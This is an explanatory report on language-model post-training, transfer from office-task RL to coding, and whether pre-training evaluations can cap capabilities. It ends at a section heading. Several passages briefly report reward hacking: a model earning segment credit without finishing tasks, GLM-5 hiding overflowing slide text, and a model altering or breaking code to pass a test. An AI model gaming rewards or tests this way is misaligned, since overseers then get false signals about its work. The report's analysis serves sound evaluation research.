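# Transfer between training task families, and whether evaluations before training can bound what the training produces

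## Background: how models are trained after pretraining and when they are tested

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The first stage of training, called pretraining, gives the model a general command of language and a large store of facts. In later stages, called post-training, developers train it to answer questions, fix software or do office work. Developers also test models for particular abilities, partly to learn whether a model could do serious harm, and they run some of these tests before a new round of training begins.

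The first question about that new round is whether training on one family of tasks, such as work with documents and spreadsheets, improves a model at very different tasks, especially coding. The second is whether a test given before further training can set a reliable upper limit on what the trained model will be able to do.

### From a base model to an assistant

During pretraining, an algorithm runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text becomes slightly more probable. The resulting base model continues text and does not treat a question as a request. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open post-training project Tülu 3, gives an example in his RLHF Book. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", both Llama 3.1 405B Base and the post-trained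 Tülu 3 405B named George W. Bush. The base model then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009, while Tülu 3 gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but it now trains on example solutions, often written by a stronger model called the teacher. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks without a solution to copy. Each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable.

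In the older form of RL for language models, the score comes from a second model trained on human preferences. The form relevant to this report uses a program to check the result. Lambert gives two examples in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. A model asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers earns the reward if the function passes a set of unit tests, which run the code on inputs with known outputs. Some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests. SFT typically makes one or two passes over its data, whereas this kind of RL can return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times.

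RL initially used a small share of training compute. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours on RL for its R1 model of January 2025, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the base model. The RLHF Book describes that share as rising, which is one reason a test of the base model alone leaves out more than it used to.

### One office task, from prompt to reward

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a familiar finance task: reviewing a company's software subscriptions and recommending which contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel. The request fits in a sentence, but the work takes many steps. Someone has to find the contracts and the workbook that tracks spending, establish the budget target and notice periods, list the active subscriptions with their renewal dates, and pull usage figures from each product's dashboard.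 They also have to put monthly and annual prices on the same basis before comparing spending with use. Converting every contract to a monthly cost makes that comparison easy, but it hides the fact that an annual contract may be due to renew automatically next week.

A language model can only emit text, so it needs other software to open a workbook. Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* describes the arrangement. The developer lists the available tools and their arguments in the model's prompt. To use the workbook, the model emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The surrounding software, known as the harness, executes the request and appends the result to the text so far, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model produces a reply without a tool call. An agent is the model together with its harness.

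The agent reaches these tools through servers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server typically gives access to one service, such as a calendar or a file system, and defines the actions the agent can take there and the data it can read. The subscription review might use a browser, a spreadsheet reader, a file system and a calendar in one attempt.

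A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including its reasoning, tool calls, results and final output. On the office tasks that Ritchie and colleagues used, successful trajectories typically have 30 or 40 tool-calling turns and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. One that they reconstructed in detail had 42 tool calls, and its goals and subgoals formed a tree of 53 nodes, nested ten levels deep.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an attempt's trajectory from its outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) graded outcomes in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, the companion paper on the same training run. Each task had its own Python program, which inspected the files and other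 traces the agent left behind and counted how many criteria they met. Suppose the subscription review has ten criteria, including a complete list of active contracts and a warning about the imminent renewal. An attempt that meets eight scores 0.8 but does not pass, because a pass requires all ten.

The team used these scores in both stages of training. For SFT, a teacher model, Kimi K2.6, attempted the 363 training tasks, and the team kept 3,000 trajectories that scored above 0.9 as examples to imitate. SFT on such trajectories normally leaves tool results out of the objective, so that the model learns to write the calls and not to predict the contents of a spreadsheet. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pipeline at another developer. That pipeline synthesises office tasks across 11 industries and 12 task types, withholds the file paths so that the agent has to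 find the material, and uses the same record of outcomes to select SFT examples and derive RL rewards.

In the RL stage, the model made eight attempts at each task. The algorithm makes attempts that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. If seven attempts at the subscription review meet four criteria and one meets eight, the average score is 0.45 and training makes the eighth attempt more probable. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from that task. SFT had to come first because the untrained model rarely completed a task. In a diagnostic with four attempts per task, at least one attempt passed outright on only 16.8% of tasks, so under a strict pass-or-fail reward the model would have learned nothing from most of the collection.

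Partial credit eased the problem, and the team also added a reward floor for effort. For an attempt that met fewer than half of its criteria, the floor was the sum of 0.05 for each tool call up to six, 0.05 for ending normally and 0.05 for using more than three different tools. The attempt received the floor or its real score, whichever was higher. For example, an attempt that made thirty calls with four tools, ended normally and met two of its ten criteria would receive 0.40 instead of 0.20. With partial credit and the floor together, 82.7% of tasks in the diagnostic produced at least one reward above zero.

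RL improves whatever the reward measures, which may not be what its designers intended. An earlier version of the office reward gave credit for segments of a trajectory, and Mehta and colleagues dropped it because the model learned to earn that credit without finishing the task. Lambert's lecture on tool use describes another case, in which GLM-5's developers trained it to produce slides. The model learned to hide text running off the slide with a line of styling code, so that an overfull slide still measured as the right shape.

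### What low-rank adaptation changes

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. The model in the office experiment, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion weights. Mehta and colleagues instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method introduced in *LoRA* (2021) that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights.

Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. For a matrix W with n_out rows and n_in columns, LoRA uses W + BA in place of W, where B has n_out rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns. Training changes only A and B, and r is called the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable weights as r(n_in + n_out), compared with n_in × n_out for the full matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 32, the rank used in the office experiment, this reduces the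 number of trainable weights from 16,777,216 to 262,144, or one sixty-fourth. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the original LoRA paper reported a reduction of up to 10,000 times.

The correction LoRA adds to a model is small, but it can affect the model's work on any subject. Mehta and colleagues applied LoRA to the attention and feed-forward matrices, the two main kinds in the model's layers, and all text passes through those layers, including source code and spreadsheets. They chose LoRA partly because earlier work had found that models trained with it lose less of the base model's abilities than models trained with full fine-tuning. That finding is only about lost abilities, so it doesn't guarantee that abilities outside the training tasks will stay the same.

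### Scores on a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with graders, which lets people compare models or follow one model over time. A model's output varies between attempts, so a score must specify how attempts are counted. The score pass@1 is the share of tasks the model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts.

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

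1 − (1 − p)^k.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that passes on 50 of 200 samples. Its chance of passing on a single attempt, p, is about 0.25, but its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 0.94.

The formula holds for one task at a time, and applying it to a benchmark's average can be badly misleading. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 50%. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is above 99.9%. This difference matters for predicting what further training might bring out.

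Chen, Tworek and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), showed that estimating pass@k by putting a measured success rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives results that are too low on average. For example, if the true chance of success is one half and k is two, the right answer is 0.75. Two trial attempts will show a success rate of 0, one half or 1, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The formula turns these rates into 0, 0.75 and 1, so the average estimate, weighted by probability, is 0.625. To correct this, they draw a larger number of samples, n, count the c that pass, and compute the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one success.

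A model's score also depends on how it is tested. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* cites one environment of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one hand-built for it. Longer time limits alone raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. A low score may therefore reflect the test more than the model, which matters especially when the score is used to set a ceiling. Anthropic advises evaluation writers that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the most likely cause is a broken task.

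### Testing before a training run

The phrase "pre-training evaluation" has two senses. Lambert uses "pretraining evals" for tests of base models. These models often cannot answer in a clean format, so the tester either shows the model several solved examples first or skips the written answer and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each option. The phrase can also mean a capability test that takes place before a further training run, whether the model is fresh from pretraining, halfway through post-training, or a released product that its developer intends to train again. This second sense is the one that matters for bounding what training produces, and "evaluation before training" is a clearer name for it.

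Pre-deployment testing examines a model at or near the form in which people will use it. In such testing, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reports how often agents pass tasks in areas such as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. An evaluation before training differs because the coming run will change the model, so the evaluation's result has to carry over to the model that the run produces.

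Suppose a developer is about to train a model on office tasks, none of which involve software engineering, and wants assurance that the model's coding ability, which bears on cyberattacks, will stay below some level. Testing only documents and spreadsheets, where the developer expects gains, would be enough only if office training had no effect on coding. Mehta and colleagues found a gain of 5.8 percentage points on a coding benchmark after this kind of training. Measuring every ability before every run is expensive, since a thorough pass through a modern set of agent benchmarks can cost more than $100,000, according to a figure that Lambert quotes. The developer therefore has to choose which abilities to measure, and the choice depends on how far the effects of training usually extend beyond the trained tasks.

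## What counts as transfer from one task family to another

A task family is a set of tasks, such as office workflows or repository bug fixes, that share subject matter, tools and a grading method. If a developer trains a model on one family (the source) and tests it on another (the target), transfer is the trained model's score on the target minus the score of a comparison model without that training. Transfer can be positive, zero or negative.

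Researchers usually measure transfer by comparing the trained model with the same model before training. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) reports the percentage-point change from the untuned model and leaves the source task out of the calculation. Both models also need the same prompt, harness, number of attempts and time limit. A longer time limit alone can raise a score by several points, so a change in test conditions could be mistaken for transfer.

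### Three measures on one set of numbers

Suppose a developer trains a model on office tasks. The model's score on new office tasks rises from 10% to 40%, and its score on a coding benchmark rises from 20% to 26%. The developer then gives a second copy of the original model the same amount of training on coding tasks, and that copy reaches 35% on the coding benchmark.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
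|---|---|---|
| Raw gain on the target | 26 − 20 | 6 points |
| Target gain as a ratio of source gain | 6 ÷ 30 | 0.20 |
| Target gain as a share of the gain from equal training in the target | 6 ÷ 15 | 0.40 |

The raw gain matters most to someone setting a ceiling on coding ability, because the risk depends on the level the model reaches, not on how its office score changed. Raw gains are harder to compare between benchmarks, since gaining six points from 20% is different from gaining six points from 90%. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore divides the gain by the room left for improvement, which gives 6/80 in the first case and 6/10 in the second.

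The ratio of target gain to source gain describes how widely an improvement spreads, but it can be badly misleading. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models only on mathematics and computed a version of this ratio from relative gains, which are gains as a percentage of the starting score. For other kinds of reasoning, the ratio was +741.5% for one model and +79.6% for another. Yet on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the first model fell from 29.7% to 23.5%, while the second rose to 40.6%.

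Their published scores explain the odd result. The first model's relative gain in mathematics averaged only about 18%, so the ratio's denominator was small. Its score on one planning benchmark also rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of nearly 550%, which far outweighed its losses on two other benchmarks. In the invented example, switching from raw to relative gains lowers the ratio from 0.20 to 0.10 without any score changing. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) includes a sensible check. It repeats the calculation with raw gains, and again without the cases that had low starting scores, and the main pattern held both times.

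Comparing the gain from training on source tasks with the gain from equal training on the target shows how well the source tasks substitute for it. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models separately in five environments and tested each model in all five. Training on a simulated shopping site raised their smaller model's score in BabyAI, a grid world, from 61.8 to 70.9, while training in BabyAI itself raised it to 86.6. The shopping site gave about 37% of the gain from direct training.

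Equal amounts of training data can be measured in problems or in tokens, however. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of one model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects, with the same training settings. Matching by tokens instead could give a different answer, because an office task that takes 100,000 tokens takes far more compute to train on than a short coding exercise. Ritchie and colleagues did not compare their office training with an equal budget of software-engineering data, so it is unclear whether their 5.8-point coding gain is a large or small share of what coding tasks would have produced.

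### How far apart two families are

Far transfer is transfer between families that share little subject matter, few tools and no graders. Two families can be far apart in one of these respects and close in another, so it's better to describe each respect separately.

Subject matter is what the model has to know, such as notice periods in contracts or the conventions of a Python library. Tools cover the actions available to the agent and the observations it gets back. Xi and colleagues treat these as two separate axes, because two environments can accept similar commands and return very different text. Graders matter because a model can learn their quirks. If two unrelated families use the same grading code, a habit that earns marks in one may also earn marks in the other.

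*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two aspects of a task's length, the number of stages and the depth of the longest chain of dependent stages. A hundred independent renames make up many stages with little dependency, while a database change that has to pass through storage, an interface and a client has fewer stages, but they build on one another. The number of stages also affects how large a gain looks. If stages succeed independently and the agent can't recover from a failure, raising the success rate per stage from 90% to 95% raises the success rate on a two-stage task from 81% to 90%, and on a thirty-stage task from 4% to 21%.

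The last axis is the form of reasoning. Hu and colleagues call mathematics and code structured, because solutions follow exact logical steps and formal syntax. They call legal and financial questions unstructured, because these require interpretation and often leave information out. In their experiments, training on mathematics improved performance on code and vice versa, but training on either did not improve performance on the unstructured subjects.

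By these standards, office work and repository bug fixes are far apart in subject matter but fairly close in length, and both require an agent to find scattered information and check its own work. There is no accepted way to combine the axes into one measure of distance. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of agents trained in one domain and tested in others, leaves more formal and causal definitions of what makes a training environment effective to future work.

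### Hard cases

Mehta and colleagues included no software-engineering tasks in their training collection, but its 27 categories included terminals and bash, a common command language. Coding agents search repositories with the same kind of commands. A coding gain after this training still counts as transfer, because the model never practised fixing a bug. However, the two task families share some tools, and training again without the terminal tasks would show how much of the gain depends on that overlap.

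A teacher model that codes well creates a different problem. A good programmer's habits, such as making small edits and testing a result before relying on it, can show up in the teacher's spreadsheet work. A student model trained on that work could learn these habits without seeing any code. Any resulting coding gain is transfer under the definition, but it would be wrong to attribute it to the office tasks if training on equally good office examples from a weaker coder produced no such gain.

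Some gains come from better formatting or from giving up less often. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. After SFT, 24% of answers skipped the requested format, and RL reduced this to 2.5%. A grader that accepted only the requested format could have counted much of that change as better reasoning, so they tracked format failures separately.

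Persistence can have the same effect. Suppose the original model in the invented example submits a patch on 60 of 100 coding tasks and 20 pass, while the trained model submits 78 and 26 pass. One patch in three works in both cases, so the whole six-point gain could come from submitting more often. The comparison is imperfect because the extra patches may be for harder tasks. The extra solved tasks matter to anyone worried about what the model will do in use, but they are poor evidence that it has become better at writing code. Persistence could also explain gains in the office experiment, because the reward gave low-scoring attempts credit for using tools and ending normally, and Mehta and colleagues did not train a version without that credit.

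The last hard case is a benchmark that the model already saw in pretraining. Mehta and colleagues could not inspect their base model's pretraining data, so they do not claim that the test tasks were new to it. The model's pretraining is the same before and after further training, so exposure alone can't explain a difference in performance. But further training might make the model better at using a solution it had half memorised, and that gain would not carry over to an unfamiliar repository. Tasks written after the base model's training data ends would distinguish that gain from one that does carry over.

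### Which comparisons can show transfer

Developers often test a model on tasks held out from its training environment. This shows whether the model has only memorised the training tasks, but it can't show transfer to another family. If every grader in an office environment checks for a total in the last row of the first sheet, a model that learns to put one there will also do better on held-out tasks. Mehta and colleagues call their held-out set of 40 tasks a "pipeline check" because it shares tool formats, grader code and task templates with the training set.

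A test on an outside family removes most of that problem. Further controls, such as running SFT and RL separately, help to show where a gain came from. Huan and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model on the same mathematics questions, one by SFT on a teacher's worked solutions and the other by RL on the correct answers alone. The RL copy was the one whose coding score rose to 40.6%, while SFT lowered the score. A developer who had seen only a combined run could have missed both effects. Mehta and colleagues tested only a model that had gone through both stages, so they cannot say which stage improved its coding.

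Changing the teacher while keeping the tasks fixed would test whether the gain comes from the teacher's habits. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used another control, RL with random rewards, in which the model goes through the same procedure but gets no information about which attempts were good. Random rewards left the format failures almost unchanged in their case, so the improvement with correct rewards came from the rewards rather than the procedure. A run on matched data from the target family provides the equal-budget comparison. Each of these controls takes about as much compute as another training run, which probably explains why few experiments include all of them.

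### Testing a gain on paired tasks

When the original and trained models attempt the same tasks, the tasks that both pass or both fail don't show which model is better. McNemar's test therefore compares the tasks gained, which only the trained model passes, with the tasks lost, which only the original passes. If training made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), an evaluation of a Yiddish language model, sets out the exact version of the test, which calculates how often a fair coin, tossed once for each of these tasks, would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

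Suppose the invented coding benchmark has 500 tasks, and the trained model gains 50 and loses 20. That is a net gain of 30 tasks, or six points. A fair coin gives a split of 50 to 20 or worse about once in 2,300 trials. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, gives a quick approximation, where g is the number gained and l the number lost:

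(|g − l| − 1)² / (g + l).

Here the statistic is 29²/70, or about 12, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the same six-point gain might come from gaining 10 tasks and losing 4. The statistic is then only 1.8, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed to compare two models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, a formula for independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as the paired test. Even with pairing, small benchmarks can miss real differences. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) reports that, for two systems that disagree on a quarter of the questions, the smallest lead a paired test can detect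 is 9.4 points with 108 questions, 5.5 points with 322, and 2.2 points with 1,985.

Ritchie and colleagues report that their trained model newly passed 77 of 731 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repository repairs, but not how many it lost. The overall scores imply a net gain of about 42 tasks, so it would have lost about 35. Dietterich's formula would then give 15, which is strong evidence that the two models differ on tasks of this kind. This depends on the counts and the scores coming from the same runs, which is in some doubt because Ritchie and colleagues count 12 newly passed tasks among the 40 held-out office tasks, where the score of 27.5% means only 11 passes in total.

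### Variation between training runs

Even a convincing paired result applies only to the model from one training run. A number called the seed sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the data and the starting values of some weights. Dietterich warned that McNemar's test does not measure the variation from these choices and suits cases where it is small. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three RL runs with the same accuracy reward but different seeds, which changed a measure of the model's behaviour by +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each change was statistically significant on its own, so a single run could have been misleading even about the direction of the effect.

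Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed and using LoRA at rank 32, as in the office experiment. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. They calculated that with this much variation, reliably detecting a true difference of 6.3 points between two recipes would take about 11 runs of each. Comparing a trained model with its untrained original would take roughly half as many, because the original doesn't vary between runs.

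Results have varied less between runs in other experiments. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation over three seeds of coding RL was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion one. A gain of 5.8 points from one run would be hard to dismiss when variation is that small. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents train a small language model, reports standard deviations mostly between one and three points but as high as 6.9 on code. Because the spread differs between recipes, it has to be measured by repeating the recipe in question. For a two-stage recipe, the repeats should include both stages. Changing the seed only in the final stage misses the variation from everything before it, a limitation that *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its own results.

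## An experiment in which office-work training improved coding

In August 2026, researchers at Surge AI, a company that sells training data and RL environments to AI developers, published two papers on the same training run. They had trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks and found that it became better at fixing software. Mehta and colleagues describe the training and report the benchmark scores, while Ritchie and colleagues try to explain the coding gain from changes in the model's behaviour.

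### The tasks and the training

The task writers looked for realistic work that strong models could not do reliably. They began with 430 tasks and dropped 27 that relied on rate-limited outside services or failed to run consistently. Of the remaining 403, the team trained on 363 and held out 40. The collection covers 27 categories of professional work, including spreadsheets, slides, calendars, web research and file management.

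According to Ritchie and colleagues, the task writers aimed for work that breaks down into many smaller jobs, with evidence scattered across files and services, requirements that constrain one another, and long chains of steps in which an early mistake spoils later ones. Work in large software repositories has similar difficulties, so practice with them in office tasks might carry over to coding. The variety of the tasks should also help, because it favors habits that are useful on most of them, such as checking intermediate results, over tricks for one spreadsheet library that are useful on only a few.

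The base model uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion weights for each token. The reported scores are for the model after SFT on Kimi K2.6's trajectories and one epoch of RL. An epoch is one pass through the 363 tasks with eight attempts at each, or about 2,900 attempts. A second and third epoch made the model worse. Mehta and colleagues interpret this as overfitting and suggest that more varied tasks would help more than repetition.

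On the hardest tasks, the reward's effort floor of up to 0.40 could favor worse attempts. Suppose seven of the eight attempts at a task meet none of ten criteria but make six calls with four different tools and end normally. Each receives 0.40. The eighth attempt meets three criteria but uses only three tools, so it receives 0.35, and training makes the group's best attempt less likely. The size of the gap hardly matters because the algorithm divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's spread, so an attempt that scores 0.05 below seven equal ones has the same influence as one that scores 0.8 below them.

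Only Mehta and colleagues mention the floor. Ritchie and colleagues describe the reward as just the share of criteria met, as does Surge AI in an earlier post about the run. Surge AI attributes the rise in the share of tasks that produced any reward, from 16.8% to 82.7%, to partial credit alone, whereas Mehta and colleagues include the floor in the 82.7% figure. Surge AI's version seems more likely, because a single tool call earns 0.05 under the floor, so almost every task should have produced some reward.

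### Scores before and after training

The trained model did better on the holdout and on all five outside benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | Trained | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs to real software repositories | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 |
| Office holdout | New tasks from the training collection | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 |
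| Toolathlon | Long tasks that combine many different tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | Conversations with users in settings such as airlines and retail | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Function calls, from single calls to multi-step work | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 |

These are pass@1 scores with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The τ²-Bench scores come from an earlier evaluation than the rest.

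*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), a later paper from the same company, says that SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 repositories. People have verified the problems, and a solution has to change several files. The original model passed about 150 of these tasks and the trained model about 192, a gain of 42.

The Terminal-Bench gain looks much smaller when counted in tasks. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks, covering system administration, security and scientific computing as well as software. If version 2 has the same number, the original model passed 40 and the trained model passed 42 or 43. Even in the best case, where the trained model gained three tasks and lost none, the result would be no more lopsided than three coin flips all landing the same way, which happens one time in four. Terminal-Bench therefore adds almost nothing to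 the evidence for transfer to coding, which comes from SWE-Bench Pro.

The 9.6-point gain on Toolathlon is weaker evidence of transfer than its size suggests. Surge AI calls the training collection "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", and the collection reuses some of the benchmark's server code and tool definitions. The team also looked at Toolathlon scores when choosing the base model and the teacher, although it kept the benchmark's tasks and graders out of training. The BFCL-V4 result is more informative about what changed. Scores on its agentic and multi-turn parts rose by 5.1 and 5.0 points, while scores on two other parts fell slightly, which fits the idea that the training mostly affected longer tasks.

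The scores for the original model look low. Qwen, which developed it, reports 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2, 72.2% on BFCL-V4 and 79.5% on τ²-Bench, all higher than the table's scores for the model after training. The test conditions differ in several ways, including that Qwen recommends some randomness in choosing tokens, while the experiment used greedy decoding, which has none. Surge AI gives another example of how much settings affect scores. GPT-5.5 came within about a point of the trained model on Toolathlon at medium reasoning effort, but its official score at the highest effort is 55.6%.

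Surge AI tested both models under the same conditions, so the low baseline doesn't invalidate the gain. But some of the gain could come from the trained model performing better under greedy decoding or in this particular harness. Anyone who estimated a ceiling on the trained model's performance from the 44.9% on Terminal-Bench 2 would also have started from a score below what the model could already achieve.

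### Tasks gained and lost on SWE-Bench Pro

The 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Ritchie and colleagues list as newly passed imply about 35 lost, and the rest of the comparison follows from the scores:

| | Trained model passes | Trained model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original model passes | 115 | 35 |
| Original model fails | 77 | 504 |

The trained model failed 35 of the 150 tasks that the original could do, and it solved 77 that the original couldn't. Some of the changes in each direction are probably noise, since a small difference early in a long attempt can change how the rest of it goes. But if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 77 to 35 would occur only about once in 10,000 experiments, by McNemar's test. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 2.9 to 8.6 points.

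The count of 77 is in some doubt because the holdout figures are inconsistent, with 12 newly passed tasks but only 11 passes in total. Mehta and colleagues distinguish an "updated final evaluation" from the one in the accepted version of their paper, so the list of newly passed tasks may come from the earlier evaluation. Surge AI's first post also has an inconsistent holdout figure, a gain of 17.3 points, which isn't possible with one attempt at each of 40 tasks because each task is worth 2.5 points.

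Fortunately, the conclusion doesn't depend on the 77. The trained model can't have lost more than the 150 tasks that the original passed. With a net gain of 42, the least favourable case is therefore 192 tasks gained and 150 lost. Dietterich's approximation then gives

(192 − 150 − 1)² / (192 + 150) = 41² / 342 ≈ 4.9,

which is still above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the two overall scores are right, the two models differ on this benchmark whatever the exact overlap.

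Surge AI's post on the coding result marks the holdout and tool-use tables as corrected, but the text does not explain what changed. The coding figure seems unaffected, since the post gives the same 5.8-point gain as both August papers, and the company's October paper on coding tasks repeats the scores of 20.5% and 26.3%.

Mehta and colleagues do not themselves claim statistical significance. They lack the raw paired results for some benchmarks, and they trained the model only once. The paired test also treats the 731 tasks as independent, although they come from only 11 repositories. If the trained model happened to suit two or three of those repositories, the interval above would be too narrow. Scores for each repository would show whether the gain is spread evenly.

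### Four habits in office work and in code

Ritchie and colleagues attribute the coding gain to "goal-directed execution", their name for an agent's ability to stay on track through a long task. They describe an agent that sets a goal, acts, uses the result to update its picture of the situation, and compares that picture with the goal. The agent splits a large goal into smaller ones and repeats the loop for each. This resembles a model of human planning that the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram published in 1960. Ritchie and colleagues divide the ability into four behaviours and illustrate each with an example from general tool use and one from code.

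The first behaviour is choosing the right immediate goal. One Toolathlon task was to find how often clicks on a homepage led to views of a store. The original model divided clicks by store views and got conversion rates above 100%. It noted that this was strange but carried on. The trained model divided store views by clicks. A SWE-Bench Pro task in the NodeBB software repository was to let callers request selected fields from stored objects. Both models found existing functions that already did this correctly. The trained model used them, but the original model wrote its own filtering and changed what happened when an object was missing.

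The next behaviour, which Ritchie and colleagues call "state construction", is building an accurate picture of the environment. For a market report, the models had to calculate yearly growth from spreadsheet cells that contained formulas. The original model treated the formulas as non-numeric and discarded those entries. The trained model reopened the workbook in a way that gave it the calculated values. A coding task in the Ansible repository required a validator that rejects reserved Python words. The original model had read the file's imports but then called a function by a name the file had not imported, and 19 tests failed. When its own test exposed the problem, it changed the test's setup instead of the faulty code. The trained model found and used the repository's central validator.

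Goal stability means continuing to meet a requirement while fixing something else. In a course-scheduling task, every course had to be at second-year level. The original model correctly identified STAT1010 as invalid, but later added it while fixing an overloaded semester and then claimed that every course met the rule. The trained model chose ENG2010 and moved another course to fix the overload. In a coding task, a parser for PowerShell data had to preserve line breaks and other control characters. The original model got this right at first, but then found an old test that expected a final line break to be removed, and broke its correct code to pass the test. The trained model recognised that the test reflected the old behaviour.

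The remaining behaviour is verification. In a library task, the original model read part of a spreadsheet, made a file of 44 books from it, and inspected that file without checking whether it had read the whole catalogue. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors. In the Element Web repository, the task was to move some functions out of a class. The original model checked that the new versions were available but left other code calling the old ones. The trained model searched for those calls, updated them and ran a type check.

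These examples make the account plausible, but the team drew them from 103 tasks that the original model had failed and the trained model had passed, which limits what they can prove. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, compared the two attempts at each task and looked for the earliest point where the failed attempt went wrong. The team then checked its reports against the raw trajectories and grouped the findings into four categories. Almost any failed attempt at a long task will contain a badly chosen goal, a missed fact, a forgotten requirement or a skipped check, so these categories might fit any set of failures.

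The roughly 35 coding tasks that the trained model lost would be a good control. If the trained model lost track in the same ways on those tasks, the four behaviours would mostly describe failure. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that their cases can't show how common each behaviour is, but they do not report analysing the lost tasks.

Their automatic counts avoid this problem because they cover all 731 pairs of attempts, including the many that failed both times.

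| Measure on SWE-Bench Pro | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| How far into a run the first test came, where there was one | 70.8% | 62.0% |
| Runs with a further edit after a passing test | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Mean lines added | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Mean files changed that the reference solution also changed | 2.69 | 3.08 |
| Mean number of read-only commands | 25.6 | 23.9 |
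| Share of retrieved text already seen in the same run | 22.5% | 14.3% |

The training changed how the model works on code far more than how often it succeeds. The trained model ran formal tests in about 536 attempts, compared with 274 for the original, but solved only 42 more tasks.

The two largest differences may depend partly on how they were measured. A formal test is a command that starts a standard test program such as pytest. Scripts that the model writes to check its own work don't count, so the original model's 37.5% may understate how often it checked. The count of added lines includes everything left in the final patch, such as temporary scripts, so the drop in the mean from 415.5 to 111.7 could come partly from the trained model removing more of those scripts. A few enormous patches can also raise a mean substantially. The median would show whether the typical patch became smaller.

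There was no automatic measure for goal stability, so the evidence for that behaviour comes entirely from the selected examples.

### Other explanations for the coding gain

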